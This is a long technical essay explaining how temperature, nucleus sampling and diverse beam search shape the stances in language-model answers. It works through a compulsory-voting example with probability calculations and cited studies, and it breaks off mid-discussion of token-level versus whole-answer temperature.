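# Do temperature, nucleus sampling and diverse beam search produce different viewpoints or only different wordings?

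## What counts as a different viewpoint

A large language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and a model typically has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The model assigns each token a probability of coming next, given the text so far. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the words "The study found that", after which a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and 3% on "students", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. A selection rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

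An answer is a sequence of tokens, often hundreds of them, and each choice of token affects the probabilities for all the later ones. Decoding is the procedure for choosing them. The simplest version always takes the most likely token, so it gives the same answer every time to the same question. Most systems instead draw tokens at random, so that likely tokens come up often and unlikely ones occasionally. Temperature is a number that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Nucleus sampling limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen figure. Diverse beam search builds several groups of partial answers side by side and penalises a group for repeating tokens already used in earlier groups.

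Suppose a user asks a model the same question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. With random sampling, the ten answers are independent draws, so nothing pushes the tenth away from the first nine. If the model has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a particular position, four runs will all miss it about 81% of the time. Diverse beam search builds its answers together, but its penalty depends on repeated tokens in the answers rather than on their meaning.

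The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run a model over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it to predict each next token better. The result is a base model, which treats a question as text to continue, so "Should voting be compulsory?" might lead to a list of further exam questions. Developers usually go on to train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's choices between answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, describes a common objective for that last step, which is to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. This produces an aligned model, the kind behind ordinary chatbots. Base and aligned models generate text through the same loop, but alignment training changes the probabilities that the loop draws on, and it can make some answers far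 more likely than others before anyone changes a decoding setting.

### Five answers to one question

The question "Should voting be compulsory?" is useful for seeing what might vary between answers. Australian law already requires voting. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Backgrounder* (2025) gives the penalty for failing to vote without a valid reason as $20, and notes that the commission has no view on whether voting should be compulsory. *Compulsory Voting in Australia* (Evans, 2006) collects the main arguments on both sides. The five answers below are invented, but their reasons come from that collection.

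- The duty answer: "Yes. Voting is a civic duty, like paying tax or serving on a jury, and the law should require it."
- The reworded duty answer: "Definitely. Citizens owe their country a ballot in the same way that they owe it taxes and jury service."
- The legitimacy answer: "Yes. When everyone votes, the parliament reflects the will of the whole electorate and not only of those who turn up."
- The liberty answer: "No. Voting is a right, and the law should leave people free not to use it."
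- The two-sided answer: "Supporters regard voting as a civic duty that gives governments legitimacy. Opponents regard compulsion as an infringement of liberty. Both have a point."

The duty answer and its rewording differ, for practical purposes, only in wording. It is hard to imagine a reader who accepts one and rejects the other. Yet they share only five words ("a", "and", "it", "jury" and "the"), while the duty answer shares eight with the liberty answer, which takes the opposite side. Judging variety by the number of shared words would therefore make the rewording seem more different from the duty answer than the liberty answer is.

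Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separate form diversity, which is variation in phrasing, from content diversity, which is variation in meaning. They asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies to simple prompts. In one prompt, a person asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set of replies ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Nothing, really". Another contained five ways of saying that nothing much had happened. Both sets varied in form, but only the first, with its conflicting replies, varied in content.

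The legitimacy answer and the duty answer both support compulsory voting, but for different reasons. The best reason to count them as different viewpoints seems to be that they respond to different facts. Evans illustrates the legitimacy argument with the British election of May 2005, in which Labour took 55% of the seats with 35% of the vote on a turnout of 61.4%, so about 21% of the electorate delivered a majority. If voluntary turnout rose to 95%, a person who cares about legitimacy would have much less reason to want compulsion, while a person who thinks of voting as a duty would have as much reason as before. Here, a viewpoint is the side an answer takes (its stance) together with the reasons and values offered for it.

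How finely to divide reasons is less clear. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, studied datasets that summarise large collections of arguments as short lists of points. They asked annotators to cut each list to the smallest set that kept every distinct idea. Annotators merged points that made the same argument, however they were worded, but kept separate reasons for the same stance apart. They were able to remove nearly half of the points. On whether routine child vaccinations should be mandatory, an annotator reduced five supporting points to two: vaccination saves lives, and children should not suffer from preventable diseases. The annotator treated the point about protecting other people as part of saving lives.

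That last merger is disputable. Someone who opposes most state compulsion may still accept it where one person's choice endangers others, and for them "it protects others" is the only persuasive point on the list. So the number of distinct reasons depends partly on who counts them and how broadly they define each one. People agree more on simpler material. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully, and for requests for advice or opinions the judgments matched 92% of the time. But that category includes questions such as what to buy for Mother's Day, and it contributed only 15 pairs, so the figure may overstate how much people would agree on political questions.

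The liberty answer differs from the duty answer in stance, the easiest difference to spot and the one researchers most often record. But a single for-or-against score leaves out a good deal. Evans notes that New Zealand requires citizens to enrol but not to vote. An answer recommending that arrangement would fall somewhere in the middle of a scale from "strongly for" to "strongly against", next to an answer from someone with no opinion. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (Plenz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recording a separate stance on each of several aspects of an issue. In its example about animal hunting, two arguments disagree on hunting for food but agree on trophy hunting and sustainability.

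Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026), in *How Different, or Different How?*, compared this finer record with a five-point scale in a dialogue system that showed people opinions on hunting. Scoring five aspects as against, neutral or for allows 243 possible positions, of which 35 occurred in their collection of 364 opinions. In a study with 63 people, both versions used the same rule for choosing which five opinions to show. Sessions that used the finer record covered an average of 13.7 of the 15 possible combinations of aspect and stance, against 11.0 with the scale. Some of that advantage was built in, because the rule selected new material in the same terms that the coverage score used. The study also found no sign that people justified the opinions more fully after seeing the wider range. The comparison does show that two opinions with the same overall score can disagree about different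 things, which a tally of "yes" and "no" will not show.

A model's reasons can also change while its stance stays the same. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had small groups of language models debate 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Depending on the group, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies were labelled "strongly agree" under friendly instructions, and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. The models' chosen answers to the original questions rarely changed. In every configuration, the first and last positions matched in more than 90% of comparisons. In one probe, after another model had pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B lowered its rating of its own earlier argument from complete agreement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, while the option it had picked stayed almost as probable as before. These were debates, not repeated samples, so they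 are not evidence about decoding, but they suggest that a change of tone doesn't necessarily mean a change of position.

The two-sided answer is hard to classify because it mentions more viewpoints than any of the other four but takes none of them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested answers of this kind on 20 divisive American issues with 7,434 participants. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average, and people approved of a balanced answer almost as much as they approved of one that took their own side. These results are a good reason to give such answers, but a model that returns the two-sided answer fifty times shows no variety of stance, even though every answer includes both viewpoints. A study can therefore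 find balance within answers without finding variety between them.

Language models also tend to give two-sided answers without being asked to. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of human feedback, instructed one language model to agree with the position in each prompt, another to disagree and a third to be diplomatic. On sensitive prompts, the answers sometimes drifted towards hedged or non-committal positions whatever the instruction, so the researchers stopped treating the assigned stances as reliable labels in their main analysis. The same caution applies to sampled answers, because only reading the text can establish which stance, if any, an answer takes.

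### When the difference matters

The distinction matters in practice because of how developers collect data for alignment training. People see a small set of answers to the same prompt, typically four at most, and choose the one they like best, so they cannot choose a position that is missing from the set. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never produces the religious reply, the data will contain no comparison between the two and won't show how many people wanted the religious one.

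If a set of answers varies only in wording, an annotator's choice among them can teach a model very little beyond style, and the problem could go unnoticed. In the voting example, an annotator who opposes compulsory voting might see only the duty answer, its rewording and two more paraphrases, and pick the best written. The dataset would then record a preference for one answer in favour of compulsory voting over three others, with no sign that she opposes it, and training on it would make the duty argument more likely. Including the legitimacy answer might have let her choice give some information about which reasons she finds less bad, and including the liberty answer would have let her express her view directly.

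Whether more variety is an improvement depends on the request. Jain and colleagues sort requests by the kind of difference a user would want, and for a question such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, the answer should not vary. When they sampled five responses to such questions, higher temperatures and general instructions to be diverse produced two different answers on average, at least one of which must have been wrong. For requests for opinions, by contrast, they count different views as the useful kind of variety. Stray and colleagues draw a similar line in choosing issues for their study, which include whether to favour carbon taxes but not whether climate change is happening.

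Contested questions usually contain settled ones, which complicates counting viewpoints. Turnout at Australian federal elections was below 60% in 1922 and above 91% in 1925, after Parliament had made voting compulsory. An answer that opposed compulsory voting by claiming it had lowered Australian turnout would give a different reason from all five examples, but that reason would be false. A measure of variety that counted this answer as a new viewpoint would reward an error, and extra randomness can be expected to produce errors.

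The question is whether temperature, nucleus sampling and diverse beam search move a model from the duty answer to the legitimacy or liberty answer, or mostly to a rewording of the duty answer. Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Theory can establish when randomness in word choice can change a position. Tests of diversity measures indicate which published numbers track meaning and which track phrasing, and decoding experiments record how much variety each setting adds and how much it reduces quality. More direct evidence comes from studies that give models survey items with fixed options at different temperatures, and from studies that do the same with open-ended answers on contested topics. Comparisons of models before and after alignment training help separate the effect of decoding from the effect of the probabilities it works on. Preference datasets built from sampled answers show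 what happens when people can choose only among the answers that sampling produced.

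## How temperature, nucleus sampling and diverse beam search pick words

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, divides the classical methods into stochastic ones, which involve chance, and deterministic ones. Temperature and nucleus sampling are stochastic and diverse beam search is deterministic, but all three use the model's probabilities for the next token.

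One invented example is enough to compare the three methods. A model is about to answer "Should voting be compulsory?", and its first token will be "Yes" (probability 0.50), "Absolutely" (0.25), "Compulsory" (0.15), "No" (0.07) or "Voting" (0.03). "Yes" and "Absolutely" both open an answer in favour, and "No" opens one against. "Compulsory" and "Voting" leave the stance undecided, since "Compulsory voting" could continue "is fair" or "is an imposition".

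### Temperature

A language model first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The usual way to turn these scores into probabilities, known as softmax, is to raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by the sum of them all. Temperature, written t, divides every score before that happens:

p(i) = exp(u(i) / t) / [exp(u(1) / t) + exp(u(2) / t) + … + exp(u(n) / t)]

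Here u(i) is the score of token i, and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The system then draws the next token according to these probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula and credits it to a 1985 paper by Ackley and colleagues.

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. For any other temperature t, you can get the new probabilities without the raw scores by raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Temperature 2 means taking square roots. The square root of 0.50 is about 0.71, the square root of 0.07 is about 0.26, and the five roots add up to about 2.03, so "Yes" falls from 0.50 to 0.35 and "No" rises from 0.07 to 0.13. Temperature 0.5 means squaring, which widens the gap between the two probabilities.

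| First token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Absolutely | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Compulsory | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| No | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Voting | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Temperature changes the odds between tokens but never their order. If one token is r times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/t) times as likely at temperature t. "Yes" is about 7 times as likely as "No" at temperature 1, 2.7 times at temperature 2, and 51 times at temperature 0.5. Very large gaps stay large. If a model made "Yes" 10,000 times as likely as "No", temperature 2 would still leave it 100 times as likely.

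In the five-token example, a higher temperature makes the opposing view more likely to appear. The chance that at least one of four independent answers begins with "No" is about 6% at temperature 0.5, 25% at temperature 1 and 43% at temperature 2. But this result depends on the example having only five tokens, and a real vocabulary is far larger.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's probabilities for six possible next tokens in a sentence that describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%, and the six tokens together have 99.9%. At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and the six together to about 54%. The other 46% is spread over a great many tokens that shared about 0.1% at temperature 1, so each of them is still improbable.

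The same thing could happen to "No". Suppose that the five opening tokens share 99% of the probability in the proportions above, and that 100,000 other tokens share the last 1% equally. At temperature 2, those others would take 94% of the probability, and "No" would fall from about 7% to 0.8%. The opposing answer would become rarer because nearly every draw would go to a token that makes no sense as the start of an answer. Real models don't spread the remainder evenly, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. But a higher temperature raises unlikely tokens as a group, and the start of a minority opinion gains no more probability than an equally likely misspelling.

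Deployed systems apply temperature to each token separately. Flattening the probabilities of complete answers instead would have different effects on which viewpoints appear.

### Nucleus sampling

Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling to deal with the long tail of unlikely tokens. They gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the beginning of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When they sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, the subject changed to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor complaining about television reporters. They attributed this to the tail, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are individually unlikely but together have too much probability. A long text will almost certainly include a few of them, and each one becomes part of the context the model uses to predict what follows.

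The remedy is to cut off the tail before drawing. At each step, the system sorts the tokens from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches a chosen threshold, p. The tokens counted so far are the nucleus. The system discards all the others, rescales what is left and draws from it:

p′(i) = p(i) / S if token i is in the nucleus, and 0 otherwise

Here S is the total probability of the tokens in the nucleus, which is p or slightly more. Software usually calls the threshold top-p.

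With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, nucleus sampling keeps three tokens in the voting example, because the running total goes 0.50, 0.75, 0.90. Dividing their probabilities by 0.90 gives "Yes" 0.56, "Absolutely" 0.28 and "Compulsory" 0.17. "No" now has a probability of zero, so no answer will begin with it. Raising p only slightly, to 0.91, would add "No" as a fourth token, at about 7%. Even at 0.9, losing "No" doesn't necessarily remove the stance, because an answer against compulsory voting could still begin with "Compulsory".

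The number of tokens in the nucleus changes from step to step, and Holtzman and colleagues found that it tends to range from one to about a thousand. In the rainbow sentence at temperature 1, "light" alone has a probability above 0.9, so it would be the only candidate, whereas an open-ended story leaves hundreds. This is sensible for facts and grammar, but on a contested question, a model that strongly favours one side will have a small nucleus at the point where the sides diverge.

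Nucleus sampling at temperature 1 only removes options from plain sampling at that temperature, so it cannot produce any text that plain sampling could not. It has a reputation for variety because it is compared with methods that look for the most probable text. When Holtzman and colleagues tried those methods on the unicorn story, they got endless repetition of the name of a Mexican university. Lowering top-p from 1 to 0.9 narrows the range of possible answers and usually makes the text more coherent.

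Many systems let users combine temperature and nucleus sampling, and the order affects which tokens can be picked. Systems usually apply temperature first. In the example, a temperature of 2 gives running totals of 0.35, 0.59, 0.78 and 0.91, so the nucleus at p = 0.9 holds four tokens and again includes "No", with a probability of about 0.14. If the system cut the tail before applying temperature, "No" would be excluded at every temperature.

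A high temperature can also make the cut-off ineffective. In the version of the example with 100,000 extra tokens, a nucleus computed after applying temperature 2 would need about 89,000 tokens to reach a total probability of 0.9, and nearly all of them would be useless. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes extreme sensitivity to temperature as a weakness of the usual cut-off methods. It proposes cutting at a sharp drop in the raw scores, so that temperature does not affect which tokens are kept.

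Experiments also often use two methods similar to nucleus sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, regardless of how the probability is spread. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, it keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

### Diverse beam search

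Ordinary beam search does not sample randomly. It looks for an answer that is probable as a whole by developing several partial answers, called beams, at once. Each partial answer's score is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means more probable text. At each step the algorithm extends every beam with every token in the vocabulary, ranks the results by score and keeps the best few. The number it keeps is the beam width.

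With a beam width of two, the voting example starts with "Yes" and "Absolutely". Suppose that after "Yes" the model gives a comma a probability of 0.6 and a full stop 0.3, and that after "Absolutely" the most probable continuation is a full stop, at 0.5. The joint probabilities are 0.30 for "Yes" with a comma, 0.15 for "Yes" with a full stop and 0.125 for "Absolutely" with a full stop. The search keeps the two most probable sequences, which both begin with "Yes", so "Absolutely" is dropped after one step. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, observed this in practice, with most of the finished texts coming from one strong beam and differing only slightly, often near the end.

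Their alternative divides the beams into groups and makes the later groups pay for repeating the earlier ones. At each position in the text, it works as follows:

1. The first group takes a step of ordinary beam search.
2. The second group scores its possible next tokens, subtracts a penalty from any token that the first group has just chosen, and keeps the best of the adjusted scores.
3. Each further group does the same, with penalties for the choices of all the groups before it.
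4. When every group has moved, the algorithm goes on to the next position.

The simplest penalty that Vijayakumar and colleagues describe is the Hamming penalty. It takes its name from a standard way of comparing two sequences, which is to count the positions where they differ. For a candidate token, the adjusted score is:

adjusted score = log-probability − λ × (number of times earlier groups chose this token at this position)

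λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most of their tasks. Much higher values outweighed the model's probabilities and produced ungrammatical text. They got the best results with as many groups as beams, so each group developed a single answer.

Suppose diverse beam search runs with two groups of one beam each, and the first group picks "Yes", which has a log-probability of −0.69. For the second group, a penalty of 0.5 lowers "Yes" to −1.19. That is still higher than the −1.39 for "Absolutely", so the second group also picks "Yes". If the penalty is also too weak to change the choice at any later position, the two answers will be identical. Meister, Forster and Cotterell (2021) point out in *Determinantal Beam Search* that diverse beam search can return duplicates for this reason.

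A penalty of 1 lowers "Yes" to −1.69, so the second group chooses "Absolutely" instead. The two answers now begin with different tokens, as designed, but both support compulsory voting. Raising the penalty λ from 1 to 100 would not help, because the penalty does not lower "Absolutely", so the second group would still choose it. The second group picks the most probable token that the first has not used, and when a model favours one side, that token is likely to begin another argument for the same side.

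Diverse beam search would reach "No" with more groups. With λ = 1, the groups choose "Yes", "Absolutely", "Yes", "Compulsory", "Absolutely" and then "No", so the first clear opposition appears in the sixth answer. With λ = 2 it appears in the fourth, but that value is well above the range that worked for Vijayakumar and colleagues. Four answers at λ = 1 would never include one beginning with "No", whereas four random draws at temperature 1 would include one about a quarter of the time.

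The first token probably matters more than most. Vijayakumar and colleagues noted that the initial words have a large influence on how far the finished texts differ. But the penalty continues at every later position, and there it can work against a difference in stance. Suppose that the first group has written "Yes, voting is a civic duty", with each word and the comma counting as one token. Compare two candidates for the second group:

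- "Absolutely yes, voting is a civic duty" repeats the whole sentence with one extra word in front. The extra word shifts everything along by one place, so no token matches the first answer at the same position, and the penalty is zero.
- "No, voting is a free choice" takes the opposite side. It has the same comma, "voting", "is" and "a" in the same places, and pays the penalty four times.

Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledged that small changes in alignment can avoid the Hamming penalty, and they tested other penalties. One penalises repeated runs of words wherever they occur, so it would apply to the shifted copy. Another spreads the penalty from a chosen word to its near-synonyms using word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers and gives similar numbers to words found in similar contexts. Choosing "Yes" could then make "Absolutely" less likely. But "yes" and "no" also appear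 in similar contexts, so it might make "No" less likely too. In their tests on image captions, the plain Hamming penalty did best.

Diverse beam search is better suited to captions than to opinions. Vijayakumar and colleagues tested it on photo captions, questions about photos, and translation. People who describe a crowded photo tend to use different words because they are describing different things in it, so a search that penalizes repeated words has a fair chance of finding different content. On a political question, one position can be phrased in a practically unlimited number of ways, so the search can avoid the penalty by rewording the same position.

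Meister and colleagues' determinantal beam search is more general. It scores the candidates as a set, rewarding each for its probability and penalising pairs that resemble each other. In their experiments they measured resemblance by shared sequences of words, so the method could still choose candidates that express the same view in different words. But it also accepts other measures of similarity, and one that compared stances would address this problem directly.

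### Which settings current models expose

Users of commercial models have less control over these settings than they used to. Anthropic has withdrawn them in stages. Its *Release Notes* (2025) record that Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted temperature or top-p but not both, and AWS's *Request and Response* gives the same rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to anything but its default. According to the reference for its Ruby software kit, Anthropic does not support setting top-p on any model released after Claude Opus 4.6.

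The newest models continue in that direction. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that setting either temperature or top-p can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and that the company removed both settings from its Python software kit in August. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to be an exception. A November 2026 note says the model's text may lack Anthropic's watermark if the request used a non-default temperature or top-p, which implies that such requests still work.

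Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for its Gemini models on 21 July 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three, and Google advises developers who want more predictable answers to write explicit instructions instead. Schmalbach reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature…* that, according to Google's migration guide, later generations will reject requests containing these settings. For now, a request to Gemini 3.6 Flash at temperature 2 succeeds and returns an ordinary answer. A researcher who didn't know this could test a range of temperatures, find no difference, and wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't affect the model's opinions.

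Earlier Gemini models do respond to the settings. The Mintlify-hosted documentation for Google's Python software kit gives ranges of 0 to 2 for temperature and 0 to 1 for top-p, so temperature 2 in the voting example is the maximum. Mintlify's *Getting Started with Gemini*, a copy of a Google Cloud guide, strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 models at temperature 1.0, the value for which Google optimised their reasoning, although it includes a request to Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1.5.

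Whether OpenAI's models accept sampling settings such as temperature depends on whether they reason before replying. Users of the company's developer forum have worked out the rules by trial. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 and received an error stating that the model supports only the default of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". A later post, *New Responses reasoning.content*, reports that GPT-5.4 accepts temperature if the request doesn't mention reasoning at all, while GPT-5.5 does not, because the two have different defaults. Tests of temperature on these models therefore tend to be run with reasoning switched off, which may not be how most people use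 them.

Moonshot AI fixes both temperature and top-p on at least one of its hosted models, with top-p at 0.95. In the voting example, that threshold would be just high enough to keep "No".

Neither the request settings that Google documents for Gemini nor those in Anthropic's software kit include beam search of any kind. Someone who wants to use diverse beam search has to run a model whose weights are public, where they can also set temperature and top-p freely. Nguyen and colleagues list several widely used open-source programs for running models that also support min-p, including Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang. Experiments on decoding have to rely largely on open-weight models and older hosted ones, so the results may not carry over to the newest commercial systems, where a user who wants a different viewpoint mostly has to ask for it in the prompt.

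## Theory: when randomness in word choice can change a position

Decoding settings act on tokens, but a stance belongs to a whole answer, and a great many answers can share one. The probability of a stance is therefore a sum:

P(stance) = the sum of p(y) over every answer y that takes that stance

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of any category of answers this way. A model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and all three count towards the same category. In the voting example, the probability of support includes the duty answer, its rewording, the legitimacy answer and every other text in favour.

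Probability can therefore move between answers in the same category without changing the stance. If a higher temperature shifts half of the duty answer's probability to rewordings of it, a sample will contain more distinct texts but the same share of opposing answers. A setting widens the range of stances only when it moves probability from one side to the other.

### When one token settles the stance

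Temperature has a good chance of doing this when the choice comes down to one token. Suppose that a model always begins with "Yes" or "No" and that the rest of the answer keeps to that side. The probability of opposition is then the probability of "No". If "Yes" is r times as likely as "No" at temperature 1, then at temperature t:

P(No) = 1 / (1 + r^(1/t))

When the odds against "No" are 98 to 2, the ratio r is 49. At temperature 2, r falls to its square root, 7, so the probability of "No" rises from 2% to 12.5%.

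| Odds of "Yes" to "No" | Temperature | Chance of "No" | Chance of at least one "No" in four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 to 2 | 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 98 to 2 | 2 | 12.5% | 41% |
| 999 to 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 999 to 1 | 2 | 3% | 12% |

At 98 to 2, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 helps a lot. A 95% chance of seeing the opposing view at least once takes about 150 answers at temperature 1 and 23 at temperature 2. At 999 to 1, which alignment training can produce, most sets of four answers would still miss the opposing view even at temperature 2. Raising the probability of "No" to 10% would take a temperature of about 3.1, well above the maximum of 2 that Google documents for its earlier Gemini models.

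Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 removes "No" in both cases at temperature 1, because the probability of "Yes" alone exceeds the threshold. If the system applies temperature 2 before the cut-off, "Yes" falls to 87.5% in the first case, so "No" can still be sampled. In the second case, "Yes" still has 97%, so "No" is removed again.

The calculation assumes that there is only one way to open in favour. If the 98% were split evenly among 49 openings, each would have a 2% probability, the same as "No", and no temperature would change the share of answers that open with "No".

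A single token settles the stance when a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, but how often it does so elsewhere is an empirical question. Some evidence suggests that a "Yes" or "No" influences what a model produces later. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a forced one-word answer into a conversation and measured its effect on a different question about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Each pair of conversations differed in exactly one token. Across 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of questions, the forced answer shifted the odds of the next one, though in the opposite direction for some questions. Removing a single pattern of internal activity, common to all the topics, left at most 17% of the effect, so part of the effect seems to come from having answered "yes" at all, whatever the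 question. But the experiment measured answers to new questions, so it doesn't rule out that a model that has just produced an unlikely "No" could still return to its more likely position within the same answer.

In longer answers, randomness in choosing the verdict word may come too late to change the position. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct work through simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and end with a yes or no. Before each token, they calculated how strongly the model favoured either verdict. On average, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, in answers where the verdict came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. By then the odds were at least 88 to 12, and presumably often much steeper. The study tested arithmetic, not opinions, and used no random sampling.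 Still, if political answers behave similarly, a model that gives its reasons first will usually have settled on a position before it writes "yes" or "no".

The turning point can also be an unremarkable word. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers from GPT-3.5, swapped in the likely alternatives at each token, and generated 30 continuations from each. In one trivia question, the final answer depended on whether a token early in the reasoning was "Robin" or "Mia". They detected such abrupt changes in 63% of the items in a letter puzzle, 43% of a set of general-knowledge questions and none of the coin-flip problems. The rate was 7% for short stories that had to end in one of two given ways, the study's closest task to an open-ended answer with two sides.

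Smaller chances of turning add up over an answer, however. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that sampling had, on average, only a 13% to 33% chance, depending on the task, of completing a text without drawing a token that substantially changed the likely outcome. Raising the temperature could therefore make changes of position considerably more common. Suppose that an answer in favour of compulsory voting has ten points at which it could turn against the policy, each with a probability of 0.2% at temperature 1. About 2% of answers would turn at least once. At temperature 2, the probability at each point rises to 4.3%, and about 35% of answers would turn at least once, though some of them would presumably turn back.

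### The cost of heating every token

Errors accumulate in the same way. If a high temperature gives each token an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 300-token answer has about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99^300), and a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance.

A 1% chance of an unsuitable token is not a pessimistic estimate for temperature 2. Suppose that at some position a model has one suitable token and gives 1,000 unsuitable ones a combined probability of one ten-millionth, equally divided. Temperature 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, which raises the unsuitable tokens' combined share to about 1%. To do better, a model would have to give unsuitable tokens extremely little probability at every position. Some wrong tokens are harmless, such as an odd adjective or a stray comma, but others put a false claim into the text.

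For nine in ten 300-token answers to be free of errors, the chance of error per token can be no more than about 0.035%. This limits how high the temperature can be set to vary the stance token, since the same temperature usually applies to every token. A cut-off reduces errors but can also remove the less likely stance. A threshold of 0.99 would keep a "No" with a probability of 2%, but it would also admit more unlikely tokens at every other position than a threshold of 0.95.

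### Token-level and whole-answer temperature

The obvious alternative is to flatten the probabilities of complete answers, so that a coherent answer against compulsory voting gains at the expense of a coherent answer in favour, and no individual token has to become more erratic. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) calls this global annealing, and calls the usual method local annealing. The two formulas are:

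token-level: p(y) becomes the product, over all positions, of p(token)^(1/t) / [sum of p(v)^(1/t) over every token v possible at that position]

whole-answer: p(y) becomes p(y)^(1/t) / [sum of p(z)^(1/t) over every possible answer z]

Token-level temperature rescales at every position, while whole-answer temperature rescales once, across all the answers that the model could give.

In a small example, opening A has a probability of 0.6 and only one possible continuation. Opening B has a probability of 0.4 and four equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that begins with B has a probability of 0.1. Temperature 2 weights each option by the square root of its probability. The token-level method applies this to the openings, giving A a weight of 0.775 and B a weight of 0.632, so B gets 45%. The whole-answer method applies it to complete answers, giving A's one answer a weight of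 0.775 and B's four answers 0.316 each, or 1.265 in total, so B gets 62%.

| Share of answers that begin with B | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level temperature | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| Whole-answer temperature | 10% | 40% | 62% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that applying temperature token by token gives a different distribution from applying it to whole answers, and they call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. For each candidate token, the token-level method adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow and then applies the power. The whole-answer method applies the power to each complete text and then adds up the results. In their example of cooling, one opening leads to a single text with a probability of 0.40, and another leads to two texts with 0.25 each. At temperature 0.5,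 which squares the probabilities, the whole-answer method favours the first opening (0.160 against 0.125), while the token-level method favours the second (0.250 against 0.160).

The size of the difference depends on how many ways there are to express each side. If a stance has total probability P, divided equally among n answers, its weight under whole-answer temperature is:

n^(1 − 1/t) × P^(1/t)

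At temperature 2 this is the square root of nP. The side with more wordings therefore gains share above temperature 1 and loses share below it. The formula doesn't depend on what the answers mean. In the example, B's share would be 62% whether its four continuations were four separate reasons for opposing compulsory voting or one reason phrased four ways.

Raising the whole-answer temperature can even make a minority view less likely. Suppose that support for compulsory voting has 98% of the probability, divided equally among 400 answers, and opposition has 2%, divided equally among four. Whole-answer temperature 2 lowers opposition from 2% to 1.4%. Token-level temperature 2 would raise it to 12.5% if the first token were a plain "Yes" or "No". A model might well have more ways of phrasing the view it usually gives, because it has learned from more examples of that view, but this is a guess.

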